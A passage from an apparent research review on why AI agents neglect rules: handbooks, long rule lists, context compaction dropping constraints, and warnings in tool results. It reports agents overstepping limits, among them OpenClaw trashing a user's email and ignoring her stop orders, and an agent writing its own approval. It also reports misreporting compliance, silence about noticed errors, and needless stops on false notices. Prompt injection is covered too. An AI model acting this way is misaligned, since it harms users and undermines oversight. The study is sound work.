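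Most of these models were fairly small, and some conversations may have exceeded the models' context windows, in which case the test removed the oldest text. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with a single rule. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), several newer models showed almost no decline over 12 turns. DeepSeek-v4-Flash retained its instructions in every test, and GPT-5.4 fell from 100% at turn 3 to 96% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%, so most of its failures already occurred early in the conversation.

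### Long handbooks

Workplace rules are often in long documents that an agent has to search and apply. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 65 office tasks in finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The user makes an ordinary request, such as dealing with the day's unread email, and the rules are in a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each task has its own version of the handbook, with different spending thresholds or different people authorised to approve a decision, so a model cannot rely on a version it has seen before.

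Programs check 824 criteria across the tasks: 592 test whether something required happened, and 232 test whether something forbidden was avoided. A run passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best result, 36.2%, at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 23.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 21.9%.

Agents could get these scores while still following most of the handbook. Tasks have about 13 criteria on average, so a model that met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 36% of runs. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, Opus 4.8's score rose from 21.9% to about 46%.

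The missed criterion was often a control, such as an approval, a hold or a limit on what the agent could change. Panavas and colleagues do not report what share of all criteria were controls, so the agents may not have missed them more often than other rules. The result therefore may not contradict the sparsity model, even though controls are among the most important rules in a handbook. Controls also tend to apply rarely, and inattention models predict more neglect of rare matters.

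The failed runs that Panavas and colleagues describe include several different failures:

- A handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal. A vice-president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee at once, and GPT-5.5 carried it out. In one run, it first searched for a valid authorisation and found none.
- A finance rule required a manager's approval for items over $5,000. Opus 4.8 found an approval for a $7,500 item and looked up who had posted it. It then mistook the junior analyst who had incurred the expense for the company's financial controller, and cleared the item.
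- An insurance request needed laboratory results from the past six months. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request with results that were one day too old, without opening the laboratory file, and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

Only the Gemini case looks like a failure to gather information, and there the agent left the laboratory file unread. GPT-5.5 looked for the authorisation and acted without it, while Opus 4.8 made an error in reasoning. Panavas and colleagues say that failing agents typically find and quote the handbook, and that its influence decays over turns and tool calls. They do not count how often each pattern occurred.

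If neglect came mainly from saving effort, a higher reasoning setting should reduce it, but the effect was small and uneven. The higher setting added three percentage points to the score for Opus 4.8 and two for Fable 5, made no difference for GPT-5.5, and lowered GLM 5.2's score by 2.7 points. Summarising did not cause the failures, since the runs never filled the context window. *Governance Decay* (2026) examines rules lost through summarising. The benchmark has no task with both a short and a long version of the same handbook, so its results do not show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

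### Many rules at once

Varying the number of rules tests more directly whether rules compete for attention. The test has to measure how reliably the agent follows each rule, because the chance of obeying all of them falls as rules are added even if that reliability stays the same. An agent that follows each rule 99% of the time obeys all 10 rules in 90% of responses, but all 80 in only 45%.

Eliav gave models between 10 and 160 rules for an essay, covering its length, its opening and closing words, and words to include or avoid. The table compares the percentage of essays that followed every rule with the percentage expected if models had followed each rule as reliably as they did when given only ten.

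| Number of rules | Claude Sonnet 5, observed | Claude Sonnet 5, expected | Gemini 3.5 Flash, observed | Gemini 3.5 Flash, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| 20 | 75% | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% | 31% | 71% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% | 2% | 51% |

Multiplication alone cannot account for the fall, so the models must have followed individual rules less reliably in longer lists. But longer lists also made the writing task harder, because a short essay had to fit in more required words. Eliav's test therefore cannot fully separate competition for attention from the difficulty of writing under many restrictions.

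Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, removed this problem with a simple task in which each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The rules are independent and all of the same kind, and a program can check every replacement. GPT-4o mini made 95% of replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The model dates from 2024, so its capacity is a poor guide to that of current models, but the experiment shows a limit on the number of rules that does not depend on conflicts between them.

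The earlier IFScale benchmark (2025) used longer lists. As Kutomanov recounts, models received up to 500 instructions, each to include a given word in a business report. With all 500, the best of 20 models followed 68%. Errors were most concentrated towards the end of the list when it had 150 to 200 instructions, and were evenly spread when it was much longer.

A much shorter list can also cause trouble if its rules are demanding. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on combinations of one to 12 rules, drawn from 36 types. The average success rate for each rule closely followed

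72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1),

where *k* is the number of rules. With eight rules, models obeyed each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but even it obeyed the whole set in fewer than half of its responses once there were seven rules.

Rules about structure, such as an exact number of paragraphs, lost reliability twice as fast as rules about words. A ban on a particular word kept 89% of its original success rate with eight or more rules in force. Vasileva found that rules that need tracking throughout the response, such as a word count, weakened fastest. This fits the prediction that neglect rises with the amount of processing a rule requires. However, the models often came close to meeting these rules, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50. A near miss shows that the rule influenced the response but the model failed to carry it out correctly.

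A rule's place in the list made almost no difference in Vasileva's test. Earlier models in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) did show position effects, but only the Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later rules more often. Eliav tested five models with 160 rules, and putting the rules in the user's message instead of the system prompt worked better for two models, worse for two others, and made no clear difference for the fifth. Models thus have no general tendency to neglect whatever comes first or last.

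### Whether agents drop the least important rules

If long lists caused the neglect that the sparsity model describes, agents would stop following minor rules and keep following serious ones. Testing this requires lists whose rules differ in importance, and almost none of these experiments used them. Gamage, Mittal, Eliav and Vasileva tested rules about wording and format, none plainly more serious than the others. So did Canaverde and colleagues, and Kutomanov deliberately made the rules alike. Handbooks do contain both more and less important rules, but Panavas and colleagues did not vary a rule's importance or measure whether agents missed serious rules less often.

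The experiments show that compliance depends on properties of a rule other than its importance. Models tend to break rules that involve continuous counting, require an action at the end of a long response, or conflict with a habit such as using bullet points. Gamage argues that formatting rules stand in for security rules because "never use bullet points" has the same form as a ban on disclosing a server's name. The stakes differ, though, and Gamage acknowledges that nobody had tested whether compliance with both kinds of rule decays at the same rate.

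Vasileva forced models to choose between rules by including pairs that no response could satisfy together. When one rule banned digits and the other required numbers with a given sum, models kept the ban 91% of the time and never met the requirement. When one rule banned a letter and the other required a word containing it, they usually included the word and never kept the ban. The models consistently favoured one rule in each pair, though nothing in the prompts made it more important. A model can therefore rank rules without weighing the losses from breaking them.

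Liu, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents*, offer an economic model that makes the contrast with sparsity precise. It describes the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of every session. In one version, the probability that an agent follows rule *i* in a file *S* is

*q*ᵢ(*S*) = *θ*ᵢ *g*(*A*(*S*)),

where *θ*ᵢ is how readily the agent follows that rule, *A*(*S*) is the total demand that the file makes on attention, and *g* is a function that falls as this demand grows. The same *g* applies to every rule, so a longer file reduces compliance with all of them in proportion. If an agent follows one rule 90% of the time and another 60%, a file that halves compliance brings them to 45% and 30%. Under a sensibly divided budget, a sufficiently important rule would stay near 90% while the minor one lost most of its share.

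In the model of Liu and colleagues, a rule's value matters to the person who edits the file but does not affect whether the agent follows the rule. An editor who deletes the rules an agent ignores may therefore remove the most useful ones. In their experiments, irrelevant rules from real instruction files reduced compliance. However, they cite two studies of real files in which compliance did not drop as the files grew within a small range. File structure may also matter, and *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) tests its effect in a factorial design.

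Vasileva's results do not fit proportional dilution exactly, because some rules weaken much faster than others. They also do not show the pattern the sparsity model requires, because the differences depend on how much work a rule demands. A fixed processing limit that affects demanding rules most would explain these results without any judgement about importance. A budget that responds to importance remains possible, because most of these experiments did not vary importance. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tests the effect of stakes more directly by varying the fine for a violation. To test stakes and competition together, an experimenter could put one rule in a long list, describe breaking it as serious in some runs and trivial in others, and then add more rules. If the budget responds to importance, compliance with that rule should fall much less in the runs that describe breaking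 it as serious.

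## How rules disappear when an agent's history is summarised

In the experiments on long conversations and long lists, the rule was normally still in the context window when the model broke it, but compaction can remove the rule entirely.

### What happens at a compaction

Most harnesses start compaction when the context window is 90–95% full, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Others start much earlier because models use long texts less reliably. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as a routine part of long jobs rather than a last resort. The agent pauses while a model, usually the one doing the task, writes the summary. Operators can choose a cheaper model instead.

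The summariser does not always receive the whole history. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that handles people's email, calendars and files. According to *Compaction*, a page of its documentation as of November 2026, its summariser receives at most 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. When a history is longer, half of the space goes to the newest messages, a quarter to the user's older messages, a tenth to the oldest messages of any kind, and the rest to samples from the remaining messages. OpenClaw also cuts the middle out of long tool results, leaving 2,000 characters, or 500 for older results when space is short. A restriction halfway through a long file can therefore be removed before the text reaches the summariser.

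The summariser also receives instructions about what to write. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces two of these prompts. In one, Anthropic asks for anything that would help the work continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." The other, the Pi prompt used by OpenClaw, has fixed headings for the goal, progress, decisions and next steps, and one for constraints "mentioned by user". With either prompt, histories of 100,000 tokens shrank to between 350 and 860 tokens on average, and histories a tenth as long produced summaries of nearly the same size.

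On the agent's next call, the model receives the system prompt, the summary and, in some systems, the latest messages word for word. OpenClaw keeps the full history on disk but sends the model only this shortened version.

In the legal-hold example, if the agent read `README.txt` early on, a later summary under the Pi headings might contain these lines:

- Goal: free 200 GB on the shared server.
- Constraints: none.
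- Done: measured all top-level folders; deleted 85 GB of temporary files.
- Next steps: remove the largest unused folders, starting with `old-mail` (130 GB, unopened for years).

Another worker could finish the job from these notes. Even the second line follows the prompt's instruction to include constraints the user mentioned, since the user mentioned none. The hold came from the legal department, through a tool result. An agent continuing from this summary would see a plan to delete the folder and nothing that forbids the deletion.

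### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that OpenClaw had started deleting her email without permission. She had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she wrote that this had worked well on her "toy inbox", but that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", during which "it lost my original instruction".

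Her screenshots show the agent running a command to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on until she ran to the computer and ended its processes. It later reported that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue herself tentatively identified compaction as the cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which she says she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She added that she might have missed one, and wrote, "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

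The agent gave a different account, which, taken literally, means it overrode a rule it knew. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This does not establish that the agent knew the rule when it acted, because Yue's question, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, restated the rule. The agent could have given the same answer after reading the rule there for the first time since the compaction.

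Losing the original instruction also cannot explain why the agent kept going after Yue sent new messages telling it to stop. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers pointed to a built-in "stop" command, and none of Yue's messages was just that word. It is unclear whether the model received her messages while it was still running commands.

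Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and an inbox of 460 emails. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using the Pi prompt. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. They then continued each of the 20 compacted sessions five times, with different wordings of "keep going", and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations. It deleted emails in two of the 25 continuations where the summary still contained the rule (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37%).

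The comparison before and after compaction is imperfect because the agent was also further through the inbox afterwards, and so closer to acting. A second comparison avoids this problem by starting from the same summaries and mailboxes. When Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of continuations with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of these 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. Some summaries may have changed the task as well as omitting the rule. In one session shown in the paper, the task was to suggest deletions, but the summary described it as deleting emails.

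### Violations before and after compaction

*Governance Decay*, published in June 2026, measures the effect in seven models from different developers. In each session, the agent receives a rule, does ordinary work, and then gets a request that conflicts with the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer when company policy forbids external email. A program checks whether the agent's final tool call breaks the rule. Five of the nine rules are company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, and four are safety norms, such as not destroying a production database. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model took the forbidden action.

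| Model | No rule given | Rule visible in full history | After summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 47 | 0 | 30 |

Each figure for a single model comes from only 27 runs, so small differences between models mean little. The contrast between the last two columns is much larger, and in further tests the missing rule accounted for it. In five of the models, agents never broke a rule that had survived compaction (90 runs), but they broke 38% of those that had not (315 runs). GLM-5.1 obeyed the rules throughout an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and restoring the rule reduced this to zero.

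In a test that swapped summaries between models, DeepSeek broke the five company policies in 93% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in only 13% when it worked from GLM's. GLM broke them in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. GLM therefore did well in the main test because it wrote better summaries, not because it was better at following rules.

The paper also compares four ways of shortening a history. Agents broke rules in 38% of runs when the harness kept only the most recent messages, 36% with a hierarchical method and 26% with an ordinary summary. They broke none when the harness kept the oldest turn as well as the recent ones. That method had an advantage because the benchmark states each rule near the start of the session. It would not preserve a legal hold that the agent found an hour into the job.

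The size of the effect depends on how long the summary can be, and the main test used deliberately tight limits. In a separate test, cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the rules from 88% to 23% and raised violations from 7% to 28%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, from zero to 78% over four rounds.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

The remedy in *Governance Decay* is constraint pinning. The harness stores the rules separately, puts them back word for word after each compaction, and checks that they are still in force in the resulting text. The pinned text is about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. With pinning, violations returned to zero in all seven models. Agents also completed 99% of permitted requests, compared with 90% when the rule was left in the full history, so pinning did not make them overcautious.

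Agents broke a pinned rule in 17% of runs when a recent message falsely claimed to be an operator's update replacing the pinned rules. Adding a statement that nothing in the conversation could override the rule reduced this only to 10%, because a model cannot reliably tell from text alone whether a message came from an operator. Text planted by an outsider can also cause a summariser to leave a rule out of the summary.

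A harness can pin a rule only after something has identified it as a rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message as it arrived and list the standing constraints, which the harness then appended to the summary. The list preserved 90–95% of constraints, while the ordinary summaries in their tests kept 17% on average. But because the model read only the user's messages, it would have missed the note in `old-mail`.

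### Compaction as costly attention

A summary leaves out some details to keep those that serve its purpose, much as people in the economic models choose which costly information to acquire. If a rule will matter again with probability *p*, and breaking it would cause a loss *L*, the rule is worth keeping when *pL* is greater than the value of the task details it would displace. A 47-token rule takes up about 8% of a 600-token summary, so leaving out a rule that will probably never apply again could be sensible. The summary should still keep the legal hold, because deleting that folder is the next step in the plan, so *p* is high, and *L* is large for the company. A summariser that omits the hold either ignores the company's loss or does not weigh losses at all.

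In practice, summaries seem to preserve the task better than the rules for carrying it out. Salle and colleagues examined 269 constraints that users gave in 44 coding sessions. The next summary lost 6% of specifications for what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could change. They hypothesise that the summariser keeps what it needs to continue the task, and loses many rules because they are needed only to continue it correctly.

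Salle and colleagues also tested agents that had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to state constraints that should persist, Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.5 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.8 and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7. The cheating in these runs began before the agent's history was first summarised, so lost rules did not start it. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may instead lead to the omissions, since an agent already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

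Training could strengthen this bias towards the task. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) jointly trains a model to carry out tasks and write summaries, which raised its scores on coding benchmarks. The training of GLM-5.2, a large open model, now includes this method. If the reward counts only completed tasks, a sentence that preserves a rule takes up space without increasing the reward. Higher benchmark scores would not show whether the summaries had become worse at preserving rules.

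Other results fit the economic models less well. When Wang and colleagues placed the same constraints at different points in a history of tool use, one summariser kept 36% of those at the start, 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. The stakes were identical, so a summariser that selected rules only by their value would have kept them at the same rate. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the constraint was to the instruction to summarise, which suggests a processing limit. Adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised that summariser's retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison, but the label may have either signalled higher stakes or simply made the constraint stand out.

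*Governance Decay* found that compaction increased violations of company policies by 50 percentage points and of safety norms by only 6. Models often refuse to destroy a database or disclose a customer's social security number even when no rule forbids it, so this difference is not evidence that summarisers devote more space to serious rules. None of these studies varied a rule's stakes while keeping everything else the same.

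Compaction also separates selecting information from acting on it, steps that rational inattention models assign to one decision-maker. Once the summariser has dropped a rule from the context, the acting model cannot take it into account, however high the stakes have become. The model could still look for the rule, since `README.txt` remains in the folder, but the summary lists the folder as already measured, so opening it again looks like wasted effort.

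## Warnings that agents meet in files, tool results and screens

An agent that opens `README.txt` a second time may still fail to use what it reads. The user asked for disk space and didn't mention any restrictions on the mailboxes, so nothing in the task leads the agent to expect a legal hold. The note also arrives in a tool result, where attackers can plant text too.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes prompt injection as placing instructions in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. To defend against this, OpenAI trains models to rank instructions by how trusted their source is. The note in `old-mail` resembles a planted instruction because someone other than the user wrote it and it tells the agent not to do what the user wants.

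An agent could try to ignore instructions from outside sources and still use the facts in those sources, but a warning contains both. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval contains no command, but the refund is legitimate only if the approval is real. An agent that disregarded all external text would refuse the refund even when it was legitimate.

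Training may also have the opposite effect. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models trust tools too much because tools are usually a source of truth in training. Top search results or a program's output tend to be more reliable than the user or the model's own memory. It is therefore unclear whether agents discount a warning in a tool result or believe it too readily.

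### Solutions that agents saw and did not use

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use valuable information that they were not looking for. They placed a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. The solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working folder for Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software). In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, notes and calendars, it was a command described in its help text as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

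Each agent attempted each task ten times. A run counted as using the solution if the agent issued any command that referred to it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent saw the solution and the percentage in which it used it. The researchers had further trained Command A, a Cohere model, on terminal tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench: saw | Used | SWE-Bench: saw | Used | AppWorld: saw | Used |
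|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81 | 37 | 98 | 17 | 98 | 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 79 | 50 | 53 | 6 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Command A | 80 | 50 | 94 | 15 | 91 | 6 |

Suspicion of a trap does not appear to explain why agents left the solutions alone. Engländer and colleagues had a second model classify the reasoning in runs where gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 saw the solution but did not use it, and it found no such suspicion in any of them. In AppWorld, the reasoning never mentioned the command in 99.6% of these runs for GLM-4.7 and 78% for gpt-oss-120b. In another 21% of gpt-oss-120b's runs, the reasoning named the command without any plan to use it. In one run, the agent listed `solution` among apps such as Gmail and Spotify, then looked up phone contacts. Agents explicitly preferred to solve the task independently in at most 5% of these runs on any benchmark.

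The agents could use the solutions. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers sent gpt-oss-120b a message when the file first appeared, asking whether anything it had observed might be relevant. This raised use from 37% to 53%. When the user's instructions told it to find and run the file, it did so in 95% of runs.

### What this means for a cost-benefit account

Using the solution would have helped the agent complete its own task, so we don't have to decide whose losses count here. In AppWorld, gpt-oss-120b failed about 60% of tasks without a solution. Suppose the command would guarantee success, but running it would reduce the agent's payoff by 1% of the value of a completed task. Running it is then worthwhile if the chance that the help text is true exceeds 1.7%. An agent that weighed these quantities sensibly would almost always have tried it.

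Rational inattention is consistent with the result if the agent decides what to look for before it reads, based on what it learned in training. Help texts in training presumably almost never offered a complete solution, so the agent would have had no reason to look for one. Engländer and colleagues similarly propose that tool results nearly always fit the agent's plan in the successful runs used as training examples, so the model learns to fetch the information it wants but not to revise the plan. On this explanation, neglect depends on how often similar benefits appeared in training, even when the text in front of the agent states the benefit plainly. The explanation also needs independent evidence of what the agent expects, because assuming that it saw almost no chance of finding anything useful could explain any failure to look.

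Some of the other results better fit the idea that attention takes effort. Raising the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 18% to 46% of the runs in which the solution appeared. Use fell to between 20% and 25% of all runs when the agent had to decrypt the solution or pick it out from 50 false versions, as would be expected if agents use information less when it is harder to process. In AppWorld, however, use stayed below 1% at every reasoning setting, even though using the solution took only one short command.

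A more prominent file name did not make agents use the file more often either. In SWE-Bench, agents used a file named `SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md` in 7% of runs, compared with 8% for one named `SOLUTION.sh`. This counts against the salience theory, at least if a long capitalised name stands out to a model as it would to a person.

Giving gpt-oss-120b a dedicated file editor also lowered its use of the solutions in SWE-Bench from 17% to 11%. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that a ready tool triggers a learned routine, which the agent follows instead of examining its surroundings. They tried three ways of training models to use such discoveries, but none made the models use them more often.

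The comparison between solutions and warnings has limits because warnings concern hazards, and safety training may make models more alert to hazards than to shortcuts. The test also did not include the strongest current models.

### Hazards outside the question

The wording of a task also affects which hazards a model mentions. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave models 64 constructed radiology descriptions, each with a lung nodule and a separate life-threatening finding, such as trapped air compressing the lungs and heart. Shin asked for all significant findings in one instruction and for a detailed work-up of the nodule in another.

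With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. With the focused instruction, GPT-4o reported it in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. When instructed to report only the nodule, none of the four ever mentioned the dangerous finding.

The description was the same each time, so the rarity of the finding and its place in the text cannot explain the difference. But a model that leaves a finding out of its answer may still have registered it and simply answered the question. Shin replies that instructions also cause the omission in human inattentional blindness, where people absorbed in one task miss something in plain view. The distinction still matters for an agent, which might leave the legal hold out when a user asks for a list of the largest folders, but later refuse to delete `old-mail`. Shin tested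 single prompts without tools or actions, so the results cannot show how often that would happen.

Competition for attention does not explain the omissions well. In a smaller test, asking one specific question about the nodule cut reporting of the dangerous finding from 100% to almost zero. If attention were a fixed budget, adding questions should reduce reporting further, or at least not increase it. But Claude Haiku 4.5's reporting rose from 0% with one question to 88% with three, as its answers grew longer. The OpenAI models stayed at zero. Shin concludes that the breadth of the expected answer matters more than the number of questions.

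Training may be able to prevent these omissions. Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding in at least 83% of cases under the narrow instructions, and in 96% even when the prompt said that mentioning anything else would count as failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9% of cases and GPT-5 in none, although only nine pairs of GPT-5 responses were usable for the ordinary focused instruction.

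Shin's image tests are the closest of these experiments to the work of agents that operate a program from images of its screen. Shin added a yellow star or a faint disc to 12 chest images, then asked models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. When counting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the four models mentioned it in 79–96% of cases. The rates may differ for a warning in a dialog box, because a star gives no information about consequences and an agent reads a screen to choose an action.

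### Useful notes beside irrelevant instructions

Agents use unexpected text when they need it to finish a task. For the test tasks described earlier, Mavali and colleagues took 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, removed a necessary fact from the user's instruction in each, and put it beside an unrelated instruction. In one task, the user wants data recovered from a damaged database. A note identifies the corrupted file and gives the expected number of records, and next to it is an instruction to save the system's kernel version to a file.

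The table gives results for six of the ten models. The first column shows how often the agent solved the task after seeing the necessary information, counting only tasks it could solve when given full instructions. The second shows how often the agent ignored the unrelated instruction after seeing it.

| Model | Used the necessary information | Ignored the unrelated instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% |
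| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% |
| Qwen-3.6 35B | 72% | 52% |
| GLM-5 | 66% | 38% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 66% | 50% |

All ten models used the necessary information in at least 57% of these cases, far more often than agents used the solutions in AppWorld. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and most of the models were different. One plausible reason for the gap is that these agents could not finish without the missing information, while the agents in AppWorld already had a way to proceed.

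Agents were also more likely to follow unrelated instructions that seemed relevant to their task. MiniMax M2.7 ignored 88% of those that had no connection with the task, 68% of those that suited the workspace, and 50% of those that resembled part of the job. In tests on MiniMax and Qwen, the useful note made agents 9 to 19 percentage points more likely to follow the instruction beside it. It mattered less whether the instruction was in command output, a code comment or a data file.

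The legal hold falls between these two kinds of text. The agent can free the disk space without it, so it is not necessary as the missing information was, but it determines whether the agent may delete the folder. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the instruction about the kernel because it was "not from the user". An agent that applied that test to `README.txt` would also reject the legal department's note.

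Defences against planted instructions can also remove useful text. Mavali and colleagues tested six defences, one of which used a second model to clean tool results before the agent read them. It cut the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini followed unrelated instructions from 65% to 3%, but the share of tasks solved fell from 36% to 1%. Another, called Task Shield, uses the agent's own model to check whether an instruction serves the user's goal. It cut the rate of following unrelated instructions to 7% with hardly any loss in tasks solved, but did not work as well with MiniMax or Qwen. Even where this check works, it could discard the legal hold, because keeping the folder does not serve the goal of freeing space.

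Some systems instead use a detector that blocks suspicious tool results. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), detectors at their default settings wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless tool results. If a detector blocks a true warning, the agent never sees it.

### Noticing a problem and saying nothing

If agents neglected warnings mainly because they distrusted tool results, they would also discount false information from tools. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, using 14 models and three tools: a web search, a subordinate agent that summarised documents, and a program that ran calculations. They replaced part of each correct result with a plausible error.

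Agents repeated a tool's wrong result in their final answers in 68% of cases for search, 40% for summaries and 36% for calculations. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, the rates were 56%, 27% and 34%. In a comparison of six models, agents adopted a wrong calculation 40% of the time when it came from the tool and 2% of the time when the user supplied it, though the two conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the agent had access to the tool. For search results, the source made almost no difference. Neither result suggests that agents systematically distrust tools.

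Many agents noticed the errors. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a wrong calculation, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases, and stated the correct value there in 73% and 64%. Summaries of two Gemini models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 60% and 67% of such cases, compared with only 4% for GPT-5.4 mini. Across the search and calculation tests, agents warned the user about the error in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated one. An agent could also remark on a benign warning in its reasoning but leave it out of its report.

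Agents are much more likely to respond to an explicit error message than to a wrong value in the usual format. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error message, 59% of trials with a wrong value, and 27% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. Three kinds of error message produced nearly identical rates, which suggests that agents respond to the message's form, though Kraishan did not vary how serious the faults were. Asking two of the models to check every result did not improve detection.

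*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these tests to the legal hold. It contains 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should carry out one and stop or ask for clarification on the other. On average, 17 models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should have carried out, but only 59% of those where they should have stopped or asked. In some tasks, the reason to stop emerged only during the work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, that reason had already appeared in a tool result.

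That figure is based on what text was displayed, so it includes both agents that overlooked the reason and agents that saw it and went ahead anyway. In one run, GPT-5.4 read out a label that marked a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. Other failures were due to timing. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent that reads `README.txt` after deleting part of the folder would fail in the same way.

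### Stopping when there is no need

Agents that heed every warning will also heed false ones. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) added false restriction notices to 51 AgentAbstain tasks that agents should have completed. The table shows how often an agent that completed the original task failed the version with the false notice, first with the normal prompt and then with an added instruction to prioritize caution.

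| Model | Normal prompt | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 86% |

Gemini 3 Flash still completed 96% of the tasks without a notice, whether or not it was instructed to be cautious. An operator who tested the cautious prompt only on those tasks would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

Xiao also tested a true restriction, a litigation hold, expressed either as an explicit warning or as plain facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped in all seven tasks with the warning and in none with the facts. GPT-5.4 stopped in 95% of runs with the warning and 48% with the facts, and Gemini 3 Flash in 43% and 14%. Some agents may respond more to the vocabulary of warnings than to the restriction. The evidence is weak, because only DeepSeek's difference was statistically significant, and in a second set of tasks the difference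 disappeared for DeepSeek and reversed for Gemini.

Checking a notice against an official record worked better than general caution. In 15 document tasks with false notices, the three models completed 13% to 33% when told to put caution first, and 73% to 100% when given labels showing how much to trust each source and told to verify the notice. In the second set of tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%. The method also requires a reliable record, which an agent cleaning a shared server may not have.

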